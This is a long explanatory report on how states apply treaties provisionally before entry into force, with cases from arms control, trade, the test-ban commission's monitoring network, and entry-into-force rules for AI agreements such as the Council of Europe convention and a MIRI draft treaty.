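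The anxiety surprised Waldock, who pointed out that no state has to apply a treaty provisionally, so a government whose constitution forbids it can decline. Canada, Italy and others made the same argument. This addresses the worry that other countries might impose provisional application on a state. But a government might still use it to get round its own parliament, because the minister who decides whether to decline is the one whose power the constitution is meant to limit.

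Another reply is that parliament can still reject the treaty, after which the government can end provisional application by notice. This may be enough for a visa or customs agreement, since the country can reverse most of the effects. The reply is less convincing where a state has already disclosed military secrets, destroyed weapons or become liable for damages.

In the Yukos case, the Hague Court of Appeal found that Russia's law on treaties allows the government to apply provisionally even provisions that depart from federal statutes. Russia had argued that its constitutional separation of powers prevented ministers from accepting arbitration without the Duma, but the court disagreed and found that Russia's Constitutional Court had accepted the government's power to apply such provisions. The law also sets a six-month period for submitting provisionally applied treaties to the Duma. The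 government submitted the Energy Charter Treaty twenty months after signing it, but the court held that the six-month period did not affect the treaty's provisional application.

The United States has been more cautious in principle. It questioned whether the Vienna Convention needed an article on the subject, and in 1968 it joined South Korea and South Vietnam in proposing to delete the article, though they did not press the proposal. American governments have still used provisional application. In 1962 a member of the Commission cited a treaty with the Philippines. The US president had put one of its provisions into effect by proclamation before the treaty was in force.

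The usual American justification for provisional application is that a president can make some international agreements without a Senate vote, under existing statutes or the president's own constitutional authority. That justification is easiest to defend when the government can meet its obligations without new legislation or money from Congress. The 1994 agreement on deep-sea mining, which the United States applied provisionally, let signatories opt out and required them to apply it only in accordance with their own laws.

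Limits of this kind are the best answer to the constitutional objection, but they create uncertainty for the other states, which cannot easily know what a partner's constitution, statutes and regulations allow. In Yukos, experienced judges disagreed about this for years. A clearer clause would require each government to name, when it signs, any articles that it cannot apply before parliament has voted. Other states could then decide whether to apply the treaty on those terms.

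### What remains disputed

The Commission did not resolve how to read clauses like Article 45. Its guidelines confirm that states may limit provisional application by reference to domestic law, but give no rule for deciding whether such a limit covers the whole treaty, single articles or kinds of article. The Dutch Supreme Court's preference for the compromise reading does not bind tribunals elsewhere. According to fDi Intelligence, Albert Jan van den Berg, one of Russia's lawyers, argued after the 2020 judgment that five legal forums had accepted five different interpretations. He had an interest in stressing the disagreement, but the decisions in the Yukos case alone produced three interpretations.

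It is also uncertain how provisional application differs from entry into force. The Commission insists that the two are not equivalent and that some rules of treaty law do not apply to provisional application, but it does not list those rules. It also left open whether a state can use a reservation to exclude or modify an article only for the provisional period, because it found little practice on the question.

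Governments may not, in practice, require other states to expressly accept an offer to apply a treaty provisionally. In 2013, Syria declared that it would apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally. The convention did not provide for this, but no party objected. If silence does not count as acceptance, it is hard to identify the agreement that made Syria's promise binding under Article 25.

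Finally, provisional application still has no general time limit. Fitzmaurice's rule might have released Russia once ratification had become improbable, perhaps years before the tax demands on Yukos began. Under Article 25 and the Guide, a government that has lost interest in a treaty must give notice, or it may remain liable for what it does long after others have stopped expecting it to ratify.

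## Which arms agreements were applied before they were in force?

A government that applies an arms agreement early is unlikely to owe damages like those awarded in the Yukos case. It matters more whether inspectors can start work and how long provisional application lasts. The table includes two agreements from outside arms control. The one on trade was applied provisionally for far longer than any of the others, and the one on seabed mining repaired a treaty that was about to take effect.

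| Agreement | What governments applied early | Period | Inspections | How the period ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty | The whole treaty | 17 July to 9 November 1992 | Yes | Entry into force |
| Treaty on Open Skies | A commission and other preparations | 24 March 1992 to 1 January 2002 | Voluntary trial flights only | Entry into force |
| New START | Parts of the protocol | 8 April 2010 to 5 February 2011 | No | Entry into force |
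| Chemical Weapons Convention (Syria) | The whole convention | 14 September to 14 October 2013 | Yes, from 1 October | Entry into force for Syria |
| Additional Protocol (Iran) | The whole protocol | December 2003 to February 2006 | Yes | Iran stopped |
| Additional Protocol (Iran) | The whole protocol | January 2016 to February 2021 | Yes | Iran stopped |
| General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade | Most of the agreement | January 1948 to December 1995 | None in the agreement | A new organisation replaced it |
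| Seabed mining agreement | The whole agreement | 16 November 1994 to 28 July 1996 | Not relevant | Entry into force |

### Inspecting Europe's armies before the last ratifications

The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty (CFE), signed in November 1990, limited the tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that its members could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. It was to enter into force ten days after every member had deposited its ratification. The break-up of the Soviet Union then raised the number of members from 22 to 29, so more governments had to ratify.

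The signatories of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe applied a few of its provisions from the day they signed it. The *Protocol on the Provisional Application of Certain Provisions* (1990) covered the exchange of military information and a consultative group for settling problems, but not the limits on weapons or the right to inspect. The arrangement was to last 12 months unless all the members agreed to extend it.

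By mid-June 1992, 11 of the 29 states had still not completed ratification, according to a history reproduced by FAS. Leaders were due to meet in Helsinki on 9 and 10 July, and the American ambassador to the talks, Lynn Hansen, realised that Armenia, Belarus and Kazakhstan would not be ready. The other 26 states held more than 90% of the weapons, but they could not bring the treaty into force without those three. Hansen proposed applying the whole treaty provisionally. American treaty lawyers rejected the idea, and he needed the approval of the president and key senators before he could raise it with other governments. Because the United States had already ratified the treaty, he was not asking them to bypass a Senate vote.

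In *Provisional Application of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1992), all 29 governments, including the three that were not ready, agreed on 10 July to apply every provision of the treaty from 17 July. The arrangement would last 120 days or until the treaty entered into force, whichever came first. The governments also agreed to count all the treaty's deadlines from 17 July, even after it was in force. Members had 40 months to make their cuts, so the deadline fell in November 1995 instead of March 1996.

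The treaty set aside its first 120 days for intensive inspections to check the figures each state had declared. A Canadian team arrived in Russia on 17 July, and an American team was due the next day. NATO countries had planned 251 inspections for the period, 45 of them American, according to FAS. Britain carried out 21 and received seven, a minister told Parliament that December (Hansard (1992)). Belarus and Kazakhstan deposited the last ratifications on 30 October, and the treaty entered into force on 9 November, after 115 of the 120 days had passed.

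Portugal and Russia, as well as the three latecomers, had yet to deposit their ratifications in mid-July. The same history's list of deposits shows that Portugal deposited in August and Russia on 3 September, although Russia had completed its domestic approval on 8 July. NATO members most wanted to inspect Russia, and provisional application let them do so nearly seven weeks before it deposited its ratification.

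The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe is the best example of provisional application bridging a short gap. Nearly every member had ratified it, and the White House already expected it to enter into force that autumn (Fitzwater, 1992, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces*). The time limit may also have helped. If Belarus and Kazakhstan had deposited their instruments of ratification more than five days later, provisional application would have expired before the treaty took effect, unless all 29 governments had agreed to extend it.

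### Syria's thirty days

Syria acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, a few weeks after a nerve agent attack near Damascus, while the United States was threatening air strikes. The convention would not bind Syria for another 30 days and has no clause on provisional application, but Syria declared that it would apply the convention at once. The International Law Commission records that the head of the inspection organisation in The Hague called the declaration a "request" and said he would forward it to the members.

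Within a week, Syria had given the organisation a first account of its chemical weapons. Under the convention's ordinary timetable, its declaration would not have been due until mid-November. On 27 September the organisation's Executive Council set deadlines for destroying the weapons, and the UN Security Council made them binding the same day. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October. Syrian workers began destroying equipment under the inspectors' supervision on 6 October, eight days before the convention entered into force for Syria.

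The threat of force and the Security Council's resolution probably contributed more to this speed than Syria's declaration did. The resolution would have bound Syria even if it had never offered to apply the convention early, but the declaration let the organisation treat Syria as though it were already a member. Neither provisional application nor full membership secured complete disarmament, since the organisation's investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons again in 2017 and 2018.

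### Preparing without a right to inspect

The Open Skies signatories applied much less of their treaty, and for much longer. From signature on 24 March 1992, they applied the articles that created the Open Skies Consultative Commission and governed its meetings. The commission first met nine days later. Each signatory also had until 22 June to tell the others which diplomatic clearance number their flights should use and which language the crews would speak. A state that ratified had to supply a list of the people who would carry out its flights, so that other governments could object to individuals.

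Before the Open Skies Treaty entered into force, its signatories did not apply the right to fly over one another's territory. According to the American analysis of the treaty reproduced by FAS, they also left out the commission's power to consider questions about compliance. The commission could work out how to share costs and set technical rules, such as how to test a radar's resolution, but the signatories had few obligations to comply with yet.

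Governments arranged trial flights among themselves instead. In *Open Skies in Turbulence*, Spitzer counts about 400 between signature and December 2001, and says they gave a valuable view of how armed forces were shrinking and moving. In April 1997, a Ukrainian plane landed in the US state of Georgia for joint flights. According to the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), it was the first military aircraft from the former Warsaw Pact to fly over the United States.

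Before the Open Skies Treaty entered into force in 2002, states made about 40 trial flights a year. The Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* lists more than 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2019, which is more than 80 a year. The greater difference was that before 2002 a government could decline a flight without breaking the treaty, so the states with the most to hide could have stayed out of the trials.

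Provisional application was supposed to end on 23 March 1993. The treaty allowed an extension only if every signatory agreed, and it had no procedure for restarting the arrangement once it had lapsed, so any one government could have stopped the commission's work by refusing consent. The signatories extended the arrangement repeatedly, for the last time in 2001, when Russia and Belarus were about to ratify.

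The long preparation helped once the treaty entered into force. Before regular flights could begin, members had to inspect one another's aircraft and cameras. UNIDIR's *Open Skies* describes how the commission drew on the trial period to decide who could attend these inspections and how several countries could conduct them jointly. Members completed the first round of inspections by July 2002, and Russia made the first observation flight in August. But countries had also developed different habits during the trials, and some of the resulting disagreements took a long time to resolve.

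New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took less time to enter into force. The two governments signed it on 8 April 2010 and applied parts of its protocol from that day, mostly to prepare for the treaty's operation. They did not yet apply the weapons limits or begin inspections. Inspections under the previous treaty, START I, had ended when it expired in December 2009. The first inspections under New START took place in April 2011, two months after New START entered into force.

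New START's provisional application did not cover inspections, so for about sixteen months neither the United States nor Russia could inspect the other's missile bases. Applying the inspection articles early could have closed most of that gap, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty until December 2010. CFE inspections could start early without the same difficulty because the Senate had already voted on that treaty.

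### Clauses that few governments used

The Mine Ban Convention, the Convention on Cluster Munitions and the Arms Trade Treaty each let governments choose whether to apply the central rules early. Only a handful of states declared that they would do so under the Mine Ban Convention. More did under the Arms Trade Treaty, including Germany, but they were still a minority of its members.

One reason is that the clauses added little. A government could use the Mine Ban Convention's clause only when it ratified, and the convention entered into force less than 15 months after it opened for signature. States that ratified later waited about six months at most. A government that had decided to give up mines could comply during the wait without making a formal declaration.

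The wording of the provisional application clause may also have discouraged some states. The clause, which Rydberg quotes, covers the first paragraph of Article 1, which forbids a state to keep mines as well as to use, make or transfer them. The convention's four-year period for destroying stockpiles is in a different article and starts only at entry into force. Under a literal reading, a government that still had a stockpile would have been promising at once not to have one.

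The Arms Trade Treaty avoids that difficulty because its clause concerns exports and other transfers of arms, not the weapons a state keeps, and a government can stop authorising transfers immediately. But a state that made the declaration on signing and never ratified could remain bound for years, as Russia was under the Energy Charter Treaty. None of the three treaties has routine inspections, so other governments would have to judge a state's compliance from public information.

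### A repair for the seabed and a substitute for a trade organisation

The 1994 agreement on seabed mining rewrote the mining rules of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Governments adopted it on 28 July, less than four months before the Convention was due to enter into force on 16 November. No government could move that date, and few parliaments could have approved the agreement in time.

States applied the 1994 agreement on deep seabed mining provisionally from the day the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took effect. A state that had supported the agreement's adoption in the UN General Assembly was covered even if it had not signed, unless it notified the depositary otherwise. Without this arrangement, the new seabed authority would have started work under rules that its members were already replacing. The agreement entered into force on 28 July 1996, after 20 months of provisional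 application.

For most countries, provisional application was again brief. But the agreement allowed states that had not yet ratified to remain provisional members of the authority until 16 November 1998, a fixed end date that kept provisional membership from becoming permanent. The United States lost its place on that date because the Senate had not acted.

In 1947, 23 governments negotiated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a set of tariff cuts and trade rules to be absorbed into a planned International Trade Organization. Eight of them, including the United States and Britain, began applying it provisionally on 1 January 1948, and others followed. The agreement could enter into force fully only when governments with 85% of the original negotiators' foreign trade had accepted it, which never happened.

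The planned organisation failed after President Truman's administration gave up seeking approval from Congress in 1950, but the tariff cuts were already in effect and governments had little reason to reverse them. They kept applying the GATT, held further rounds of negotiations under it and added members, reaching 128 by the end of 1994. The World Trade Organization took over in 1995, and the original agreement ended that December, after 48 years of provisional application.

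Governments applied the GATT provisionally instead of ratifying it, which somewhat weakened its rules. They had to follow Part II, which contained most of the rules on fair trade, only as far as their existing laws allowed. The United States used this exception for three decades to put extra duties on subsidised imports without first showing that they had harmed an American industry. Countries that had brought their own laws into line could object, but the exception was part of what everyone had agreed to apply.

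A government could leave the GATT on only 60 days' notice. Few did, because leaving risked the lower tariffs other members charged on their exports. The arrangement lasted because staying remained profitable, even for governments that would never have ratified the agreement.

### How Iran stopped twice

Iran's safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in force since 1974, lets inspectors check the nuclear material that Iran declares. An Additional Protocol helps inspectors look for undeclared activities by giving them more information and short-notice access to other places. The model text for these protocols allows a state to apply one provisionally before it enters into force.

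In October 2003, after inspectors had found years of undeclared nuclear work, Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would sign the Additional Protocol to its nuclear safeguards agreement and follow it while ratification was pending. It signed on 18 December. Inspectors gained access to more sites, but Iran described its cooperation as voluntary, and its parliament never ratified the protocol.

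Iran's talks with the three European governments broke down in 2005. The Iranian parliament passed a law requiring the government to end its voluntary measures if the IAEA referred the country to the UN Security Council. On 4 February 2006, the agency's board voted to report Iran to the Council. Two days later, Iran informed the agency by letter that it would follow only its safeguards agreement. The agency's wider access ended immediately, after about 26 months.

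In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran committed more formally to applying the protocol provisionally from January 2016, and its government agreed to seek ratification by October 2023. In return, other countries lifted sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, but Iran kept applying the protocol for almost three more years.

Iran's parliament intervened again in December 2020, days after the assassination of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist. It passed a law ordering the government to stop applying the protocol unless Iran received relief from sanctions. On 15 February 2021 Iran told the IAEA that it would stop on 23 February. The agency negotiated a temporary arrangement under which some cameras kept recording, but inspectors could not see the recordings, and Iran was to hand them over only if sanctions were lifted.

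Iran needed only a letter each time to stop applying the Additional Protocol provisionally, and it gave at most eight days' warning. It did not have to renounce its signature or prove that another state had broken a treaty. If it had ratified the protocol, the clearest legal way out would probably have been to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice and a statement of reasons. A six-month notice period, like the one Waldock proposed for the Vienna Convention, would have required Iran to keep giving inspectors wider access until August in both 2006 and 2021. That would have given diplomats time to negotiate, though Iran could have ignored the notice period.

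Ratification would not have guaranteed access either. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran's parliament voted to suspend all cooperation with the IAEA, including under the safeguards agreement that had been in force for half a century. Other governments could call that a breach of a treaty in force, a stronger legal complaint than they had in 2021, when Iran ended a step it had always called voluntary.

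Inspections are also harder to protect than investments after a state stops applying a treaty. Investors in Russia could still bring claims over events that took place while the Energy Charter Treaty applied. The IAEA kept the information it had gathered in Iran, but that information became less useful each month as Iran built new centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, without the same monitoring.

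Iran kept applying the Additional Protocol for months after the European talks had failed and for years after the American withdrawal, while it still hoped for something in return. Its parliament ended the arrangement once that hope had faded. GATT members could leave almost as easily, but they received lower tariffs as long as they stayed, whereas Iran had lost much of its sanctions relief long before it shut the inspectors out.

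## What can an organisation do before its treaty is in force?

Some treaties rely on an existing agency. The inspectors whom Iran shut out in 2006 and 2021, for example, worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was founded in 1957. Many new treaties provide for a new organisation instead, but the article that creates it has no effect until the treaty enters into force. To hire staff, write procedures and buy equipment before then, signatories often set up a preparatory commission, an interim body that hands its work over to the permanent organisation.

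The test ban treaty's commission has been preparing for the treaty's entry into force since it first met on 20 November 1996. It cannot hand over its work yet because nine of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty have not done so.

### Creating the commission by resolution

The states that had signed the test ban created its commission by a resolution adopted in New York on 19 November 1996. The resolution was separate from the treaty and did not have to wait for anybody's ratification. CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996) gives the text. (The commission publishes under the initials of the future organisation, CTBTO.)

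The resolution gave the commission legal standing as an international organisation, so it can sign agreements with governments, employ people and own equipment. A state becomes a member when it signs the treaty. Members share the costs according to the United Nations scale of dues, adjusted for the difference in membership. Only citizens of signatory states can work for the secretariat. Members try to decide by consensus. If they fail, the chairman postpones the vote for 24 hours, after which a two-thirds majority can decide matters of substance.

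Ratifying the treaty does not change a state's position in the commission, so Russia kept its seat and vote when it withdrew its ratification.

The commission will end when the first conference of the treaty's parties closes, and its assets, debts and functions will pass to the permanent organisation. The drafters hoped this would happen soon. According to FAS, the treaty's two-year minimum delay was partly meant to give the commission time to build the monitoring system. But the resolution sets no calendar date for the commission to end, so it can continue as long as its members fund it.

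A resolution can create an organisation quickly, but the members may still disagree about how to run it. *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO* (Johnson, 1996) reported that the commission's first session ended on 22 November 1996 without agreement on a budget, a structure or staff. The provisional secretariat opened in Vienna the following March.

### A network of 337 facilities

The commission's largest task is to build the International Monitoring System, a network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number of these facilities that are certified, which means they meet the technical requirements and can operate as part of the network.

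| Type of facility | What it detects or does | Planned | Certified at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic station | Vibrations in the ground, reported continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic station | Vibrations in the ground, reported on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic station | Sound travelling through the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound station | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
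| Radionuclide station | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 |
| Laboratory | Analyses samples from radionuclide stations | 16 | 14 |
| Total | | 337 | 307 |

The network is therefore about 91% complete. Eight more stations were installed but not yet certified, and work had not started on 13.

Stations send their measurements to a data centre in Vienna, mostly in near real time. Software there combines signals from different stations to work out where and when something happened, and analysts review the results. The centre sends the raw data and its bulletins to the signatories. The commission also gives data to tsunami warning centres, and in 2025 Cuba and Peru became the 21st and 22nd states to sign agreements for this purpose.

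The commission needs each host country's permission to work there and has the legal standing to negotiate for it. By the end of 2025, 50 of the 89 host states had signed an agreement or arrangement covering matters such as maintenance, taxes and customs duties, and 42 of these were in force. In the other countries the commission has to rely on less formal cooperation, which can delay spare parts at customs.

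### Detecting the North Korean tests

The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, in 2006, 2009, 2013, 2016 (twice) and 2017. In 2006 it was far from complete, but more than 20 of its seismic stations recorded the explosion, which was smaller than one kiloton. More than 90 recorded the test in February 2013.

Seismic signals can show that an explosion probably took place, but not that it was nuclear. To establish that, the network looks for radioactive gases such as xenon, which can leak from an underground test and drift with the wind. A station in northern Canada detected xenon about two weeks after the 2006 test. The network found none after the 2009 test, and a Japanese station detected traces 55 days after the 2013 test.

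North Korea announced all six of its nuclear tests, so other governments would have known about them without the monitoring network. The detections show that the network works, but not that it would catch a country trying to hide a small explosion. In a February statement, CTBTO (2026) said the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

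The American accusation against China concerns an explosion below that threshold. Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said that China carried out a test on 22 June 2020 with a seismic magnitude of about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that his evidence included data from one of the network's stations, in Kazakhstan. Yeaw also said that China hid the test by decoupling, which usually means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to weaken the vibrations.

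The commission's head, Robert Floyd, confirmed that the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, but said that these data alone could not establish the cause with confidence (CTBTO, 2026). NPR (2026) reported that only one station had recorded the signal.

### What the commission cannot do

Inspectors at the site might help settle the dispute, but the commission cannot send them. Under the treaty, a party could request an inspection, and at least 30 of the 51 members of an Executive Council would have to approve it. The council will not exist until the treaty enters into force, and until then no state has to let inspectors in.

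The commission can prepare for inspections. It has been drafting a manual, testing equipment and training inspectors. Its inspection division has 33 of its 325 staff. It held large exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* (2025). The third took place in Namibia in October and November 2026. Floyd told Kommersant that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part, including Russians. One group acted as inspectors while others played the inspected state and the states that had asked for the inspection. The organisers planted evidence for the inspectors to find, but used no nuclear material.

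The commission also cannot rule that a state has broken the test ban, because it has no mandate to judge compliance. It gives the data to its members, who draw their own conclusions. The draft declaration at the 2025 Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the CTBT acknowledged that states could use the full system for verification only once the treaty was in force.

According to the same declaration, states send their data on a "testing and provisional operational basis". The commission cannot compel them to continue. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test site on the White Sea killed several people and released radioactive material. Over the next few days, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data to Vienna. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending it was voluntary. The commission could only report the stoppage and ask for the data.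 Entry into force would make sending the data a legal duty, although a government could still breach it.

### Who pays

The commission's budget for 2026 is $80.6 million plus €58.7 million. CTBTO reports this as $139.3 million, counting one euro as one dollar, but it was worth about $145 million at the exchange rate of November 2026. The reported total is the same as in 2025, so inflation has reduced what the commission can buy.

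Meanwhile the oldest equipment is wearing out. The commission was created to build a monitoring system and hand it over, but it now pays to rebuild parts of it. In 2025 it worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate major parts of existing facilities. Members helped by giving up $12.4 million they could have taken back from an earlier budget surplus, and $9.9 million of that went towards sustaining the network.

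More members are also failing to pay on time. By the end of 2025 the commission had collected about 84% of that year's dues, compared with 93% to 95% a year earlier, depending on the currency. If members' dues covered the whole budget, about $13 million and €10 million were unpaid.

CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists 95 states that had paid their 2026 dues in full by 23 August and 27 that had paid in part. Israel and Egypt had paid in full, and China and Russia in part. The United States and Iran were on neither list. Some governments pay late in the year, so the August figures do not show how much will remain unpaid at the end of it. China, for example, had paid all its 2025 dues by the end of that year, according to CTBTO. But the European Union was worried enough to urge states to settle their arrears "without further delay" (The Brussels Times, *EU urges nuclear ban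 treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*, 2026).

A member loses its vote if it has not paid within a year of receiving its bill. This is a mild penalty because the organisation usually decides by consensus. The United States lost its vote in May 2007, when it owed $38 million and was responsible for nearly a quarter of the budget, according to The Washington Times (2007). Officials in Vienna warned that they could not complete the network without the money and that other countries might also stop paying.

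In 2001 the United States, under the Bush administration, stopped contributing to preparations for on-site inspections but continued to support the monitoring stations, which were already producing useful data.

Bringing the treaty into force might not solve the financial problem. The permanent organisation for the Chemical Weapons Convention was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget in November 2026, largely because of unpaid American dues. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the organisation might have to pause its work on destroying chemical munitions in Syria.

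### Commissions that prepared for a shorter wait

Other preparatory commissions had less time and fewer responsibilities.

| Commission | Created by | Members or participants | Period before entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | An annex to the agency's statute | 18 states | October 1956 to July 1957 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A resolution of the signatories | All signatories | February 1993 to April 1997 |
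| Test ban treaty | A resolution of the signatories | All signatories | Since November 1996 |
| High Seas Treaty | A resolution of the UN General Assembly | Open to all UN members | April 2024 to January 2026 |

The chemical weapons commission worked in The Hague with its own provisional secretariat. It drafted inspection procedures, designed the forms on which governments would declare their chemicals, and tested equipment. It also trained inspectors after the sixty-fifth ratification had fixed the treaty's starting date. It could not settle every dispute among its members, so it passed the unresolved questions to the first conference of the parties in May 1997. The new organisation took over the commission's work and began inspections that June.

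Unlike the test ban commission, the chemical weapons commission did not operate a verification system before its treaty entered into force. Verification under the chemical convention depends on states declaring what they have and letting inspectors check, and states did not have to do either until then. The test ban's stations can record an explosion from outside the country that caused it. Engineers also have to run such a network to test it, so it is hard to separate preparing the network from using it.

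The chemical weapons commission also had a clear end point, the first conference of the parties. Every signatory could help write the rules until then, when those that had not ratified lost their say. Supporters of ratification in Washington cited that loss as one of their arguments.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's interim commission was smaller. It could borrow from the United Nations to cover its expenses, and it prepared the agency's first programme and budget. It also chose some members of the agency's first Board of Governors.

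The High Seas Treaty's commission is closer to a series of meetings than an organisation, and UN staff serve as its secretariat. It has drafted rules on procedure and finance for the treaty's first conference. Countries that will not have a vote at that conference can still help to prepare the rules.

### Does the commission help the treaty or the holdouts?

Supporters of the test ban argue that a working commission sustains a stalled treaty by giving governments a reason to meet, maintaining a group of trained experts and making it harder to claim that nobody could verify a ban. If the states whose ratification is still needed ratified tomorrow, most of the monitoring system would be ready.

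The holdouts' conduct supports part of this argument. Six of the nine are members of the commission, and several take an active part in its work. China had another infrasound station certified in 2025, nearly three decades after signing. Russia hosted training for station operators the same year, although it had already withdrawn its ratification. The United States gave voluntary support, and its accusation against China relied partly on the network's data. These governments evidently find the system useful even though they have not accepted the ban.

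But their cooperation has not led to ratification. No state on the list of 44 has ratified since Indonesia in 2012, although the network has kept growing. The near-absence of nuclear tests is also hard to credit to the commission, because the five nuclear-weapon states had all stopped testing before it existed. North Korea tested knowing that the network would probably detect the explosions.

Critics can argue that the commission gives signatories too little reason to ratify. A signatory gets the data, a vote and access to jobs whether or not it ratifies. It can use the monitoring network to watch its rivals without accepting inspections or a binding ban on its own tests.

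These benefits do not seem to discourage ratification much, since 179 of the 188 signatories counted by Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) have ratified. Indonesia did so after more than fifteen years in the commission. States that have not ratified give other reasons, such as their rivals' weapons, the pace of disarmament and doubts about detecting small explosions. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, so membership benefits cannot explain why they stay out, although the ratifying states have encouraged them to attend the commission as observers.

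The critics have a better case when they say the commission puts no pressure on holdouts. Its members lose nothing by waiting, and the holdouts decide how long the commission lasts because it ends only after the treaty enters into force.

A fixed end date might have put some pressure on states that had not ratified the test ban, as it did in the chemical weapons case, but end dates do not always work. The United States lost its provisional membership of the seabed authority in 1998 and still has not ratified the Convention on the Law of the Sea. An end date could also have closed the only organisation able to run the test ban's monitoring network.

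The ratifying states could instead try to keep the commission open but reserve its data for themselves. That would require changing the rules in a body where the holdouts also vote. It would hurt the United States less than some other holdouts, because the United States has its own worldwide system for detecting nuclear explosions. The United States, Russia and China together host about 80 of the 337 planned facilities. If they responded by withdrawing their stations, the ratifying states would lose much of their ability to monitor the three countries whose tests they most want to detect.

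## Which states should have to join an AI agreement before it takes effect?

The first binding treaty devoted to AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature on 5 September 2024 but is not yet in force. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The convention would require its parties to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine and can complain about decisions based on AI. According to the Council of Europe, governments need not apply the convention to national security, and it does not cover national defence or most research. It would therefore do little to limit how powerful AI systems become.

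### Five ratifications needed, one received

Article 30 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires ratification by five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU's ratification counts towards the five, whereas under the High Seas Treaty it would not. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified on 15 May 2026. Because the EU is not a member state of the Council, at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from countries that are.

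Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June, according to the Council of Europe (2026). On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, still showed that only the EU had ratified. Even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, the convention could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027 because of the three-month wait.

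Some reports are wrong about which states have ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) said that the convention had reached its threshold and would enter into force that November. It listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified. The Dutch Treaty Database shows that the United Kingdom and Norway have only signed, and that France has not signed separately from the EU. The Council's web page may add to the confusion by listing the EU under "Parties", although a treaty has no parties until it is in force.

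The AI convention's low threshold has not brought it into force quickly. The Convention on Cluster Munitions collected 30 ratifications in just over 14 months, while the AI convention had one ratification after 25 months. None of the EU's 27 members has signed for itself, so the missing ratifications will probably come from the Council of Europe's other 19 members, 15 of which have signed. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino, together with the EU, could bring the convention into force without the United States or Britain.

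China could not help bring the Council of Europe's AI convention into force, because only Council members, the EU and the other states that took part in the drafting can sign it, and China did not take part. Under Article 31, the Council can invite other countries to join only after the convention has entered into force, and every existing party must agree. If the United States had already ratified, it could therefore keep China out.

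These rules do little harm in a convention about individual rights, because a country that lets its citizens challenge automated decisions is no less safe if its neighbour does not. Under an agreement to stop building more powerful AI, however, a country that stopped could fall behind one that carried on.

### A draft treaty with no starting condition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, has drafted an AI agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training any new AI model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and require approval for training above 10²². Owners would also have to keep any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16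 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility.

None of the draft's fifteen articles covers signature, ratification or entry into force, but three depend on the date the agreement takes effect. Article V gives members 120 days from that date to find their chip clusters, move them to declared sites and register them. Article XIV requires a review conference after three years. Article II treats further training of any model that existed on that date as "post-training", which has a stricter limit of 10²³ operations.

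If governments adopted the text as it stands, the default rule in Article 24 of the Vienna Convention would apply, and every state that had negotiated the agreement would have to ratify it. If only the United States and China had negotiated it, this would have the same effect as a clause requiring both to ratify, but if fifty states had, any one of them could prevent the agreement from taking effect.

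The rest of the draft assumes that both powers are members. Scher and colleagues write that no agreement would be viable without them. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus and approves inspections of suspected sites. Inspectors from both would have to be present at any training run above 10²² operations and approve it in writing. If the agreement took effect with only one of them, no such run could be approved.

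*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an alternative draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads power more widely. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members, and decides most questions by majority. The council could work without the United States or China. But it needs ten members present to make decisions, so it couldn't act if the treaty took effect with only five ratifications. Drafters therefore have to choose the conditions for entry into force and the voting rules together.

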